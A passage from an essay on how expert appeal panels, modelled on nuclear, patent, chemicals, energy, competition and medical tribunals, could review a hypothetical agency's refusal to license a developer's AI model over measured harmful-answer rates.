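| US nuclear licensing boards | One lawyer, two technical members | Usually the lawyer | The disputed points in an application | Often years; targets of about five to nine months from December 2026 | Nuclear Regulatory Commission, then a federal appeals court |
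| European Patent Office technical boards | Two technical members and one lawyer; three and two in harder cases | Usually a technical member | The whole decision, mostly on the earlier evidence | Around two years | Enlarged Board, on narrow grounds |
| EU chemicals agency board | Usually two lawyers and one technical member | A lawyer | The points the company disputes, including the science | Often more than a year | EU General Court |
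| EU energy agency board | Six people with senior experience in energy or regulation | One of the six | The points the company disputes | Two months in 2018, four under a 2019 law | EU General Court |
| UK Competition Appeal Tribunal | A lawyer and two others, often economists or business people | The lawyer | Depends on the statute | From a few months to more than a year | Court of Appeal, mostly on law |

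### The American nuclear licensing boards

Congress set the makeup of the nuclear boards by law. The U.S. Code's *Atomic safety and licensing boards* requires one member "qualified in the conduct of administrative proceedings" and two with technical or other qualifications that suit the case. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), its chief judge usually picks the three from a standing pool of full-time and part-time lawyers, engineers and scientists. A few people could fill either kind of seat. The NRC's *Atomic Safety and Licensing Board Panel Members* lists Paul Abramson, who had a doctorate in physics and a law degree, as both a legal and a technical judge.

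In most of the boards' cases, unlike Tarn's, an opponent of the plant asks for the hearing, and the agency's staff often argue on the applicant's side. An applicant can also demand a hearing if the staff refuse its application. In either case, the board makes its own findings on the disputed points instead of asking whether the staff's view was reasonable, and it leaves the rest of the application to the staff.

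A dispute over nuclear waste in Utah shows how a mixed panel works with a numerical safety limit. In 1997, a group of power companies called Private Fuel Storage applied to store up to 40,000 tons of spent fuel in casks on the Skull Valley Goshute reservation. The state objected that F-16 fighter jets flew through the valley about 7,000 times a year and that one might crash into the site. Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's limit, the companies had to plan for such an accident unless its probability was below one in a million per year.

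To estimate the probability, the board multiplied the crash rate per mile flown by the number of flights and the effective area of the site in square miles, then divided by the width of the flight path in miles:

(2.736 × 10⁻⁸) × 7,040 × 0.1337 ÷ 6 ≈ 4.3 × 10⁻⁶ per year

That was more than four times the limit. The companies had assumed a wider flight path. They had also cut their estimate by 85.5%, because they expected most pilots with a failing engine to stay in control long enough to steer away from the casks. The same cut would have lowered the board's figure to about 0.6 in a million, which was within the limit. The board rejected the cut in March 2003, because accident reports did not convince it that pilots in an emergency would reliably avoid the site.

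So the result depended on how frightened people behave, something Weinberg thought science could not predict. The technical judges could check the arithmetic, but a lawyer with long experience of witnesses could probably assess the evidence about pilots as well as they could. Lawyers on an AI panel may likewise be as able as its technical members to estimate how persistent attackers will be.

The companies then argued that the casks would survive a crash. In February 2005, after a closed hearing, the board agreed by two votes to one. Peter Lam, a nuclear engineer, dissented because he thought the companies' analysis was too uncertain and left too small a margin of safety. Abramson, who was also technically trained, disagreed with him, and the chair, a lawyer named Michael Farrar, cast the deciding vote with Abramson on how steel behaves when a jet hits it.

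A third engineer would have been better able to judge the analysis, but Lam's objection was partly about acceptable risk. The Commission upheld the decision in September 2005, with one member dissenting. The agency issued the license in February 2006, almost nine years after the application, but the companies never built the site.

Boards have seldom refused a license outright. One did in 1984 because it lacked confidence in the quality control at the Byron reactors in Illinois, but an appeal board sent the case back and the licensing board approved the plant later that year. Counting refusals understates the boards' influence, since the Utah companies had to spend two more years on their case and other applicants have changed their plans to settle an objection. Gayed (2026) reports in an investor newsletter, *The NRC Put a Clock on Reactor Hearings*, that the agency expects hearing requests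 in 15 proceedings a year and expects about a third of those proceedings to reach a hearing on the evidence.

The agency employs the boards' judges, and the Commission can reverse them, although it usually accepts their findings of fact unless they are clearly wrong. President Trump dismissed one of the commissioners in June 2025, and after *Slaughter* a court would be unlikely to stop him from dismissing others. The Commission can also settle an issue for all plants at once, which generally keeps that issue out of individual hearings. Patel (2026), in *Federal Court Upholds NRC’s Generic Severe-Accident Review for Nuclear Plant License Renewals*, reports that a federal appeals court approved the Commission's generic analysis of severe accidents in July. An AI agency could likewise set its 1% limit in a general rule, leaving a panel to decide only whether a model met it.

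### Faster nuclear hearings

The ADVANCE Act, which Congress passed in 2024, gave the NRC two years to complete hearings on certain reactor applications. An executive order in May 2025 told the agency to decide on any new reactor within 18 months and on the continued operation of an existing one within a year. The agency's old timetable allowed about nine months for the evidence alone, and cases usually took longer. The law firm Orrick complained in *NRC Proposes to Streamline Contested Hearings in Licensing Proceedings* (2026) that the process was formalistic and costly and that many of its problems had little to do with safety.

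The NRC's *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026), the rule it proposed in March, left hearings with the boards because the boards are independent, combine legal and technical expertise, and can concentrate on hearings. The agency did change the timetable. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) describes the final version of October 30, under which a hearing starts as soon as practicable after a board accepts an objection. Previously, boards generally waited for the staff to finish their technical review.

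According to Gayed, the rule sets target dates 262 days after the hearing notice for the most complex cases, 217 for most renewals and amendments, and 147 to 162 for the simplest. In a complex case, the board has 135 days to decide the accepted objections and can extend that deadline only in extraordinary circumstances. The agency dropped a plan to make opponents set out more of their evidence at the start. The new rule applies to proceedings the agency announces on or after December 3, 2026, so nobody yet knows whether boards can meet the dates without overlooking mistakes.

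An AI agency could copy the early start. If Tarn disputes the definition of a harmful answer during testing, a panel could settle that point before the agency counts such answers. But the reforms mainly help applicants the agency intends to approve. The NRC expected its proposal to have little effect on hearings about applications it had refused, which are the cases most like Tarn's.

The agency made a more drastic change to the separate hearings that the law requires for new reactors even when nobody objects. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Introduces Major Overhaul of Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026) explains that the agency now uses these hearings for early public participation and no longer thinks they call for detailed findings. The campaign group TMIA objects in *NRC guts mandatory sufficiency hearings for Reactor Licensing Effective June 8, 2026* that the hearing used to be an independent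 check on the staff's finished work and now takes place before that work exists. The objection seems fair. The public may learn about a project sooner, but the hearing can no longer catch errors in the staff's safety review. This matters for AI because no developer would appeal the grant of a license it should not have received.

### The European patent boards

The EPO's technical boards of appeal also give specialists the majority, and they usually have a technical chair. When a board overturns a refusal, it can itself grant the patent or send the application back. Board members work full-time for renewable five-year terms, and the office can remove them during a term only on serious grounds.

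Under rules from 2020, the boards mainly review the earlier decision, mostly on the facts and evidence the parties have already presented. A party must justify raising a new argument late. These rules speed up cases and discourage companies from saving their best evidence for the appeal. In AI, they could leave a panel studying an older version of a model that its developer had already retrained. Tarn might prefer to submit the new version in a fresh application, which would be sensible if the agency could decide it quickly.

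The boards set aside roughly half of the decisions they review in disputes between a patent owner and an opponent, and a somewhat smaller share of refusals. The Enlarged Board above them accepts petitions about unfair procedure far less often. The original examiners aren't necessarily wrong half the time, because people choose which decisions to appeal, and an applicant may win only after narrowing its claims. A developer could similarly win by accepting a permit limited to vetted customers.

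The patent boards also learned that a fixed term does not guarantee independence. In December 2014, the EPO's president barred a board member suspected of misconduct from the building. The Enlarged Board had to consider whether to propose the member's removal, but ended the proceedings in 2016 because its members felt threatened by a letter from the president. The EPO's member countries then gave the boards their own president, and the boards moved to a separate building in 2017. An AI panel would need similar control over its building, staff and discipline, particularly if the agency's head had lost cases before it.

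### Chemicals, energy and the *Aquind* case

The European Chemicals Agency can require a company to do more tests on a substance, sometimes on animals and at great expense. An appeal normally suspends the demand, and the agency's director has 30 days to correct the decision before the board of appeal takes over. The board then decides whether the company has shown an error, including a scientific one. In a 2019 case about triclosan, a germ-killing chemical used in toothpaste, the EU's General Court held that the board did not have to repeat the agency's whole evaluation, but that it had to look for more than manifest errors, which are all a court would look for.

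This standard would suit Tarn's complaint about vague answers. A panel could reread the 30 transcripts itself without repeating every other safety test in the file.

The board of appeal at the EU's Agency for the Cooperation of Energy Regulators (ACER) took a more cautious view of its job. Aquind, a British company, wanted to build a power cable between England and France and asked for an exemption from some EU market rules. French and British regulators could not agree, so the case went to ACER. In June 2018, ACER refused the exemption because it did not believe the project was so risky that Aquind would abandon it without one.

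Aquind appealed in August. The board heard five experts whom the company had invited (General Court of the European Union, 2020) and upheld the refusal in October. It looked only for a manifest error, reasoning that it should defer to the agency on complex economic and technical questions because judges do. Yet several of its members probably knew more about power markets than any judge who would see the case later.

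The General Court annulled the board's decision in November 2020, and the Court of Justice upheld that ruling in March 2023. The legislation provided for board members with relevant experience. Campos Sánchez-Bordona (2022) pointed out in *Opinion of Advocate General Campos Sánchez-Bordona* that it also allowed the board to exercise any power the agency had. If the board looked only for obvious mistakes, the General Court would be conducting a limited review of a limited review, and nobody independent of the staff who refused the exemption would fully examine the technical argument. Oosterhuis's commentary on the judgment, *The CJEU Judgment in C-46/21 P, Aquind v ACER* (2023), calls the boards "expert mechanisms of conflict resolution".

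ACER objected that the law gave six part-time members only two months to decide a case, which is very little time to redo a complicated economic assessment. The courts did not accept this as a reason for weaker review, and they were right as a matter of law, because a lack of staff does not change what a statute requires. But a legislature that wants a full review has to fund it. A later law raised the limit to four months, which is still short.

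Aquind never got the full review it had won. According to the General Court of the European Union's *Aquind Ltd v European Union Agency for the Cooperation of Energy Regulators* (2025), the company returned to the board in February 2021, after Britain had left the EU's energy market. The board ruled that June that it no longer had authority over the cable, and the General Court agreed. Aquind then sued ACER for its costs and for lost profits, which it estimated at up to about £226 million a year. The General Court rejected the claim in June 2025, and MLex's *Aquind appeals ACER’s interconnector exemption refusal to EU's top court* (2025) reports that the company appealed again that August.

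A delay of that length would make an AI appeal worthless. The delay came from a dispute that the legislature could have prevented with one sentence on the standard of review. An AI statute should state whether its panel decides technical questions for itself, rather than leave the panel to borrow a standard designed for courts.

Two later cases further limited ACER's board. Agence Europe's *General Court interprets EU rules on allocation of cross-border costs* describes a 2024 judgment that annulled a board decision on who pays when the electricity grid is congested. According to IEU Monitoring, the court annulled it partly because the board had not properly explained why it chose its method for tracing power flows. In 2025, the General Court held that companies cannot challenge ACER's general rules before the board, only its decisions in individual cases. Under the same rule, Tarn could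 take the 3% result to an expert board but would have to challenge the 1% limit in an ordinary court.

### The Competition Appeal Tribunal

Britain's Competition Appeal Tribunal uses a different kind of mixed panel, in which a lawyer, sometimes a High Court judge, sits with two members from a part-time pool that includes economists, accountants and business people. All three vote, and any of them can publish a dissent. For some decisions, such as fines for price-fixing, the tribunal hears appeals on the merits, with witnesses. It can review merger decisions only on the grounds a court would use in judicial review.

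The merits appeals gave firms a real chance of overturning a regulator's decision. In 2010, the communications regulator Ofcom ordered Sky, a pay-television company, to supply its main sports channels to rivals at prices Ofcom set. Ofcom based the order on evidence of how Sky had negotiated with the rivals. After hearing the appeal for 37 days, the tribunal found in 2012 that Ofcom had largely misread that evidence. The Court of Appeal sent part of the case back to the tribunal in 2014, and Ofcom dropped the order in 2015, more than eight years after it began investigating.

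Ofcom and the government thought such cases gave large companies too much power to delay, because firms could bring large amounts of new evidence and a tribunal of three people who had never run a regulator could reopen a judgment that had taken Ofcom years. BT and other phone companies replied that Ofcom both wrote and applied the rules, so somebody with economic expertise had to check whether its decisions were right. Parliament sided with Ofcom, and the Digital Economy Act 2017 required the tribunal to apply the principles of judicial review in most telecoms appeals.

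Later that year, in an appeal under the old rules, the tribunal found that Ofcom had wrongly defined the markets for high-speed business lines. The ruling removed the basis for an order that BT rent unused fiber to competitors. BT might well have lost under the new test, because economists can reasonably disagree about where a market ends. We can't tell from the case whether the tribunal was right, so we don't know whether the old rules prevented a costly mistake or kept a useful competitor out of the market. The benefit of expert appeals is generally hard to measure for this reason.

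The same argument arose over the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, which lets the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) impose rules on the largest technology firms. Those firms wanted appeals on the merits because the CMA's orders could force them to redesign products that millions of people use. The CMA replied that it hoped to settle many problems by discussion, and that firms would treat the discussion as preparation for a trial if they could reargue the whole case on appeal. Smaller rivals and the consumer group Which? also opposed merits appeals, which tend to favor whoever can afford the most experts.

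Parliament compromised by letting a firm appeal on the merits against a fine but allowing only judicial review of an order that changes its product. The House of Lords had voted to remove the merits appeal for fines, but the Commons restored it. Under the EU's AI Act, too, companies get the fullest hearing when they challenge fines.

The British argument against merits appeals is weaker for AI permits. Sky could keep selling its channels on its own terms during an appeal, so it had reason to prolong the case. Tarn cannot release its model until it wins, so it would usually want a quick decision. The argument about delay applies better to a developer that fights a suspension while its model stays on the market.

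### Whether expertise justifies closer review

British courts have not accepted that expertise alone entitles a panel to examine a decision more closely. In 2006, Sky bought 17.9% of the broadcaster ITV, and the government later ordered it to sell most of the stake. Sky argued that the Competition Appeal Tribunal, as a specialist body, should apply a more searching form of judicial review than an ordinary court. The tribunal disagreed, and so did the Court of Appeal in 2010, because Parliament had told the tribunal to apply the same principles as a court. The tribunal's expertise could help it understand the evidence but did not change the test.

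This ruling looks like the opposite of *Aquind* because the two courts were interpreting different statutes. The EU law gave ACER's board all of the agency's powers, whereas the British law expressly limited the tribunal. The two rulings suggest that a legislature can choose either standard, as long as it says so explicitly.

It is harder to justify paying for experts and then telling them to defer. If two people on Tarn's panel know how to test models, and both can see that ten of the 30 "successes" were refusals, they should be able to correct the count even if the agency's mistake was reasonable. An expert panel limited to judicial review can still be useful, because it needs less explanation from the parties and decides quickly. Meta challenged an order to sell Giphy, a library of animated images, and had a ruling about six months later, in June 2022. The tribunal upheld only one of Meta's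 complaints, a procedural one about confidential evidence. The CMA reconsidered and ordered the sale again that October.

Closer review makes the most sense for measurement. If the panel could also replace the 1% limit with its own, Tarn would have a reason to appeal every refusal in the hope of drawing lenient members, and different panels might apply different limits. The Utah board avoided these problems because it had to apply the Commission's one-in-a-million limit, so it could concentrate on whether the companies had met it.

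### Whether members defer to one another

A mixed panel may have less variety of opinion than its membership suggests, because the lawyer may accept whatever the engineers think about a test, and the engineers may accept whatever the lawyer thinks about the statute. Each group would then in effect decide its part of the case alone. This might do little harm, since each would mostly decide what it knows best, but a developer would have reason to object if a single engineer had in effect decided the technical half of its case.

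There is little direct evidence of whether lawyers on technical tribunals vote against the specialists, because members deliberate in private. The EPO's technical boards do not publish dissents, so outsiders cannot tell whether their lawyers ever do. The nuclear boards do publish dissents, and in the Utah case the members did not split by profession.

The closest research comes from medicine. *Doctors on Tribunals* (Richardson and Machin, 2000) studied the English tribunals that decide whether to release psychiatric patients from hospital. Each panel had a lawyer, a psychiatrist and a third member from neither profession, and the psychiatrist also examined the patient before the hearing. The study found that this confused the roles of witness and judge, because the psychiatrist could give the other members what was in effect medical evidence, and the patient might have no proper chance to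 answer it.

Most technical judges do not examine anyone, so the finding does not directly apply to them. But an expert on Tarn's panel could easily try a few attacks on the model at home and tell the other members what happened. A statute could forbid private testing and require the panel to put any technical point of its own to both sides before relying on it. The EPO's boards also try to limit deference to the chair. The member who prepared the case gives an opinion first, the chair speaks last, and nobody may abstain.

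### Choosing the members

On a panel with two technical members and one lawyer, like the nuclear and patent boards, the specialists can check each other. Experts make mistakes that only other experts notice, such as the aspartame board's error about the ages of the rats. A panel with two lawyers and one specialist, like the chemicals board, needs half as many experts, which would help in a field as small as AI testing, but the lawyers couldn't easily tell when the specialist was wrong.

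The Unified Patent Court began hearing European patent cases in 2023. Its central division has two lawyers and one technical judge, and its appeal court usually has three lawyers and two technical judges. Lawyers have the majority at both levels, perhaps because the court's judgments bind companies across many countries. An AI panel would have less need for a legal majority if its decisions could be appealed to an ordinary court, since judges there could correct its reading of the statute.

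Permanent members become experienced at running hearings and do not depend on a developer for their next job, but their knowledge can go out of date. The NRC lists a legal judge, Paul Bollwerk, who served full-time from 1991 to 2025 and then returned part-time. Such long experience helps in running hearings, but not in judging tests of the latest models. An AI tribunal might therefore appoint lawyers for long terms and technical members for short ones, or let the technical members keep working part-time in universities. ACER's board uses part-time members from public bodies, which avoids ties to energy companies, but some may still work for a regulator with an interest in the rules.

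### Proposals for an AI tribunal

Maritza Dominguez Braswell, a federal magistrate judge in Colorado, proposes a specialized tribunal for AI disputes in *Law at the speed of innovation* (2025). She argues that legislatures and generalist courts are too slow, and that judges with many other cases cannot study each new technology in detail. A tribunal could settle problems as they arose, on real facts, so lawmakers would not have to anticipate every one. She describes three possible designs without committing to one.

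The first resembles the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, which hears employers' objections to workplace safety citations. The commission is separate from the Labor Department, which writes and enforces the safety rules. Tarn would benefit from that separation, since the people who refused its permit could not also hear its appeal. The commission's judges are lawyers, however. Dominguez Braswell would train adjudicators in how AI systems work and fail, which would help them question an expert but would not enable them to rescore a transcript. A legislature that wanted a mixed panel would have to add technical members with votes.

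A separate agency can also stop working if nobody fills its seats. The Review Commission lost its quorum in April 2023 and still lacked one two years later, so it could not decide pending cases. A developer whose permit depended on such a body might wait longer than the useful life of its model. An AI statute could let members stay until their successors arrive, or send cases straight to court if the tribunal has no quorum.

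Under the second design, the tribunal would hear a case only if both sides agreed. Dominguez Braswell suggests this for private disputes, where two companies might each prefer a fast expert decision to years in court. It would work less well for licenses, because an agency that expected a court to defer to it would have little reason to agree to a tribunal that might not defer.

The third design would leave the case with an ordinary court, which could send technical questions to the tribunal for a non-binding answer. A judge could ask the tribunal how many of Tarn's 30 answers would have helped an attacker, then decide the questions about the statute and the evaluator without it. This comes close to the division Kantrowitz wanted for his science court. In the United States, Congress would have to allow the tribunal's answer into the record. It would also have to decide what happens if the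 tribunal counts 12 harmful answers and the agency's count of 30 was wrong but reasonable.

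## A technical committee with a non-voting legal adviser

Specialists could also decide the whole appeal and consult a lawyer who has no vote, as a reader of the 2024 model bill suggested. In Tarn's case, three people who understand model testing would rule on the transcripts, the evaluator and even the meaning of "training", after hearing a lawyer's view of the law. Britain has long used this arrangement to discipline doctors and try minor crimes, and its courts have worked out in some detail how a lawyer can advise a panel without taking over its decision.

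### Legal assessors in medical hearings

The General Medical Council (GMC) registers British doctors. If it receives a serious complaint, a panel of three can restrict or suspend a doctor's registration or strike the doctor off. At least one member must come from medicine and at least one from outside it. Until 2016, every panel also had a legal assessor, an experienced lawyer who advised but did not vote.

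The Privy Council's *General Medical Council (Legal Assessors and Legally Qualified Persons) Rules Order* (2015) sets out the assessor's duties. The assessor answers the panel's questions about the law of evidence and procedure, and must also speak up unasked if the panel might be about to make a legal mistake or if something irregular has happened. The assessor can help draft the decision without being a party to it. A panel with an assessor cannot meet unless the assessor is present.

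The assessor normally advises the panel in front of both sides. The panel can take advice in private if it has begun its private discussion and thinks an open exchange would hinder it. The assessor must afterward tell the parties what the panel asked and what the answer was, and put both in writing.

In *Nwabueze v. General Medical Council* (2000), an assessor told the parties about advice given to the panel in private, but the chair treated this as a formality and announced that the panel had found some charges proved. The Privy Council, which heard doctors' appeals at the time, ruled that the parties should have been able to comment before the announcement, while the panel could still change its mind. In *British Medical Association v General Medical Council* (2016), the judge, Hickinbottom, notes that the doctor still lost on this point because the Privy Council found no material defect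 in the advice.

A panel can reject the advice. If the assessor gave it outside a hearing, the assessor must record the question, the advice, and the panel's refusal and reasons, and every party gets a copy. The 2015 rules contain no matching duty for advice given at a hearing, presumably because the parties have already heard it. This leaves a small gap, because a doctor may know that the panel rejected the advice but not why.

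### Why voting chairs replaced the assessors

Since 2016, a medical panel has not needed an assessor if its chair is a lawyer. The chair votes, as do the other two members. The Department of Health's *Explanatory Memorandum* (2015) to the new rules presents the change as part of an effort to manage cases better before and during hearings. A chair with legal training can set deadlines and settle procedural arguments, which an assessor can only advise on.

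*The General Medical Council and Professional Standards Authority* (Ewing and Duff, 2015) reports that 65% of respondents to the government's consultation opposed letting panels sit without an assessor. That figure is weaker evidence against the change because 39 of the 53 opponents sent identical replies that gave no reasons. The others worried that doctors without a lawyer would lose a source of impartial help, and that one person could not both run a hearing and advise on the law. The government replied that many tribunals with legal members manage without an assessor.

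The published evidence on the change is thin and comes mostly from the bodies that made it. The Department of Health did not prepare an impact assessment. Ashcroft, in *Sitting as a legally qualified chair with the Medical Practitioners Tribunal Service*, reported after two years that many more hearings were finishing on time or early. Ashcroft, who worked for the tribunal service, credited the combination of legal chairs and more preparation before hearings, so the chairs' own contribution is unclear. Finishing on time doesn't show that panels reached better decisions. The GMC says that legal chairs have made hearings more efficient and that no medical tribunal has needed an assessor since December 2023.

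The Nursing and Midwifery Council (NMC), which regulates nurses and midwives, is now making the same change, mainly to save money. Assessors cost it more than £4 million a year, according to its *FAQs*. The NMC's *Supporting improvements to our Fitness to Practise process* (2025) claimed that legal chairs and stronger case management lead to quicker decisions, but cited only a 2018 report by the medical tribunal service. AvMA, a patient safety charity, expected the same legal oversight for less money but warned that hearings would become more legalistic.

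The NMC's *Open Council 28 April 2026* (2026) reports that 70% of the 7,784 respondents to a public consultation supported legal chairs, but 52% of the 67 nursing panel members among them were opposed. Some panel members feared that their colleagues would defer to a chair who was also the legal expert. One who had sat with legal chairs at another regulator said those chairs never gave the panel legal advice. Panel members who are not lawyers stand to lose work as chairs, which may have influenced their answers, but they also know best how panel discussions go. The new rules took effect on October 1, and the NMC (2026) set out to recruit 140 legal chairs.

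In 2024, the UK government put senior officers back in charge of police misconduct hearings in England and Wales. The lawyers who had chaired the hearings became non-voting advisers. Ministers mainly wanted police chiefs to have more say over whom they dismissed, so the change is weak evidence that legal chairs had failed.

An AI tribunal would have much less reason to economize on legal advisers. The nursing regulator receives more than 500 new complaints a month, while an agency that licenses only the most capable models might hear a few appeals a year. Hiring a separate lawyer for each appeal would cost very little compared with the testing.

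Giving the lawyer a vote can also mean that the parties hear the legal advice too late to correct it. Under the 2015 rules, a legal chair may advise the other members in private and disclose that advice only in the final decision. The British Medical Association, the doctors' union, challenged this in court and lost. Hickinbottom reasoned that a full member of a tribunal may discuss the law privately with the others, just as a medical member may discuss medicine. The chair must reopen the hearing only if fairness requires it, for example when an important legal point arises that nobody has argued.

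Giving parties a right to answer a lawyer's advice only when the lawyer has no vote is a sensible rule for tribunals in general, but it can oddly treat the same advice from the same lawyer differently. The medical tribunal service drew its non-voting legal assessors and its voting legal chairs from the same pool. A lawyer could therefore give the same advice as an assessor one day and as a chair the next, and the doctor would have a right to answer it only on the first day. The nursing regulator intends to hold its legal chairs to the same disclosure duties as its assessors, with certain exceptions, so a legislature could give the lawyer a vote and still require openness.

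### Magistrates and *Clark v. Kelly*

Most criminal cases in England begin and end before magistrates, who are usually volunteers with no legal qualifications. A legal adviser sits with them. Under guidance that England's most senior judge issued in 2000, any advice the adviser gives in private is provisional. The adviser must repeat its substance in open court, let both sides respond, and then say whether it still stands. The adviser should join the magistrates in their private room only if they request it in open court, and should return to the courtroom after giving the advice.

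The leading case on private advice came from Scotland, which had a similar system. Christopher Kelly, accused of stealing two boxes of chocolates, faced trial in Kirkcaldy before a single lay justice. The justice's clerk, a lawyer employed by the local authority with little job security, always gave legal advice in private. Kelly argued that this was unfair whether or not the clerk was part of the court. If the clerk was, the court was not independent, and if not, the justice should not be taking secret advice from an outsider.

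In *Clark v. Kelly* (2003), formally *Procurator Fiscal, Kirkcaldy v Kelly*, the Privy Council ruled that Kelly could have a fair trial if the court followed a procedure much like the English one. The judges disagreed about whether the clerk was part of the court. Lord Hoffmann thought the clerk was, at least for the purposes of a fair trial, because a lawyer's advice is bound to influence people who are not lawyers. He concluded that the clerk needed some independence even without a vote, and could not, for example, be the victim's father. Lord Bingham thought the label unhelpful and preferred to ask how the trial would work in practice. He also said that a clerk who offered the justice any opinion on the facts would be guilty of "a culpable dereliction of duty".

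The case also shows that courts can easily neglect such safeguards. Scotland's highest criminal court had told clerks in 2000 to raise debatable legal points openly. More than two years later, lawyers for both sides agreed that Kirkcaldy's clerk still wasn't doing so, and Kelly's lawyer said that other courts often ignored the guidance too. A statute for AI appeals would therefore need to provide a remedy for secret advice, such as giving the losing side a right to a new decision if the advice was wrong.

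### Technical advisers who sit with judges

English courts sometimes use the reverse arrangement, in which a judge decides and technical experts advise. In ship collision cases, experienced mariners called nautical assessors can sit with the judge and answer questions about seamanship. They have no vote and the judge can reject their advice, but it can carry great weight because the parties normally cannot call their own experts on the same subject. In *The Bow Spring* (2004), the Court of Appeal held that the parties should see the judge's questions and the assessors' answers, and have a chance to comment on them. This is essentially the rule from *Clark v. Kelly*, applied to technical rather than legal advice.

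Patent judges can also appoint scientific advisers. Before the House of Lords heard *Kirin-Amgen* (2004), a dispute about a genetically engineered drug, the Oxford biochemist Michael Yudkin taught the judges the science. There is little systematic evidence on how often such advisers change a judge's mind. Their influence, like a legal adviser's, is hard to measure because a judge who follows good advice and one who simply defers to the adviser write much the same decision.

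### A design for AI appeals

The adviser to an AI committee should not come from the agency's legal office, whose lawyers may have approved the refusal and would have to defend it in court. The head of the department could appoint a small pool of lawyers for fixed terms and assign them to cases in rotation, with a rule against dismissing them for their advice. In the United States, someone who only advises probably does not count as an "officer" under *Lucia*. The powers discussed below might change that, but a formal appointment would avoid a dispute over their status. Advisers would need to follow the same conflict-of-interest rules as the specialists.

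The statute should list the questions the committee must refer to the adviser. The British medical rules cover only evidence and procedure, so a list modelled on them would leave out Tarn's best argument, that the statute does not apply to its model. The list should include which models the statute covers, which side has to prove its case, what evidence the committee may use, whether someone was biased, and whether the agency properly adopted the standard it applied. The adviser should also have to raise legal problems that nobody else has noticed, but should not say whether an answer would help an attacker or whether a thousand attempts are enough.

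Both sides should receive the question and the advice in writing, with perhaps three working days to respond. The advice would stay provisional until the adviser had read the responses and confirmed or changed it. The committee would publish the final advice with its decision. If the advice described secret test questions, the public version could omit them, but Tarn would still need to see the legal reasoning.

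A committee that rejects the advice, whether at a hearing or outside one, should have to give legal reasons in writing. Suppose the adviser says that making artificial training text does not count as "training", and the committee replies that excluding it would let dangerous models escape regulation. That is a good reason for a legislature to change the statute, but the committee would have to tie it to the statute's wording or purpose to justify reading the existing law differently.

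A medical assessor can warn a panel about an irregularity, but the 2015 rules give the assessor no power to stop the hearing. The legal adviser in an AI license appeal could have the power to pause the case for two working days, long enough for both sides to respond to a warning. A longer pause would let one lawyer delay a license for reasons that nobody had yet tested.

The adviser might also refer a disputed point of law to a court. Scottish courts had a similar procedure, called a stated case, in which the clerk drafted a document setting out the justice's conclusions for a higher court to review after the trial. American federal courts cannot give advisory opinions, so Congress would do better to let the side that lost on the point take it to court immediately, if the adviser certified that the point was open to real doubt and that a ruling on it could end the case. Federal trial judges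 can already certify legal questions for early appeal in a similar way. The committee could keep working on the transcripts while the court considered the point.

### Tarn's appeal

The committee should first decide whether the statute applies, because Tarn needs no permit if it does not. The engineers confirm how much computing Tarn used for the training run and for the artificial text. The adviser provisionally concludes that both count, which puts the model over the threshold. Tarn objects, but the adviser considers the objection and stands by the advice, which the committee accepts. Tarn can raise the point again in court, where an American judge would decide it afresh under *Loper Bright*.

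The adviser next tells the committee that the agency could not lawfully apply its 1% limit, because it had not published the limit and invited comments. The committee agrees, and it does not set its own limit because the statute leaves that to the agency. It still decides the failure rate, so that the two sides need not argue about it again once the agency has properly adopted a limit.

The evaluator who used to work for a rival made 400 of the 1,000 attempts. The specialists can say whether this person's results look unusual, and the adviser explains what the law requires if they find a conflict of interest. Here, the adviser says the committee must set aside the evaluator's work even if nobody can show that bias affected it, which leaves 600 attempts and 12 successes.

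The specialists then reread the 12 transcripts and decide that five contain refusals or advice too vague to use. That leaves seven successes, a rate of about 1.2%. The adviser doesn't comment on the answers but interrupts when one member mentions a private test that neither side has seen. The committee agrees to ignore the test.

The case goes back to the agency with a finding of seven successes in 600 attempts. Tarn still has no permit, but the failure rate is less than half what the agency claimed, and the agency must defend its limit in public before using it.

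### If the committee ignores the adviser

Committees would probably not reject legal advice often. The handbook for Scottish justices told them to accept it unless they had a good reason not to, and Bingham expected that they usually would. But AI specialists may be more confident than volunteer magistrates, particularly when a legal rule seems to conflict with safety. If the adviser in Tarn's case had said that generating text was not training, for example, the three engineers might have overruled the advice because they considered the distinction technically meaningless.

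The duty to give reasons would expose this mistake, and the right to go to court would correct it. Under the approach in *Nwabueze*, the court could check whether the advice the parties never saw was legally sound, which judges are well qualified to do, and if it was, let the decision stand despite the lapse in procedure. The drawback is that a careless committee would have less reason to follow the rules, so members who repeatedly fail to disclose advice should lose their seats.

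Giving the legal adviser a vote would do little, because two engineers who agreed with each other would outvote one lawyer. The lawyer could publish a dissent, which would help Tarn on appeal, but published advice and the committee's reasons for rejecting it would help Tarn just as much. A vote might also lead the committee to discuss the law only in private, unless the statute required otherwise.

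### If the adviser takes over

The adviser is more likely to have too much influence. An adviser who drafts the decision can strengthen some findings and obscure others. One who sits through the whole private discussion, as the medical rules require, can also influence it with a well-timed question. In 2001, the European Court of Human Rights considered a complaint from a woman who had failed to pay a fine. A magistrates' clerk in Corby, England, had questioned her vigorously about her finances, then joined the magistrates in their private room before they sentenced her to 14 days in prison unless she paid in installments. The court rejected her complaint because the clerk had acted only on the magistrates' behalf, but she could reasonably have wondered who had decided her case.

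An AI committee should follow the magistrates' practice instead of the medical one. The adviser would join the private discussion only to answer a legal question, then leave. A committee member would write the first draft, and the adviser would mark legal errors on it. The committee would keep a record of every exchange with the adviser, which a court could inspect if Tarn had evidence that the adviser had strayed into the facts. The adviser could still hint at an opinion through facial expressions, but these rules would make it difficult for a lawyer to decide quietly that 3% was too dangerous.

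Giving the lawyer a vote has the advantage of making them take public responsibility for the result. But it might also increase their influence, as the nursing panel members feared. In their consultation, one legal representative asked how anyone could balance out a chair who said, "I know the law, this is right". Three specialists may find it easier to disagree with an adviser, who has to persuade them, than with a colleague who also chairs the hearing. If a legislature wants the lawyer to vote, it should probably have a specialist as chair.

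### If the committee treats acceptable risk as a technical question

Suppose the agency publishes its 1% limit after hearing objections, and Tarn's application returns to the committee with the same seven successes in 600 attempts. That rate is above 1%, but it is only an estimate, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 2.4%. The committee might still refuse the permit and consider this simple arithmetic.

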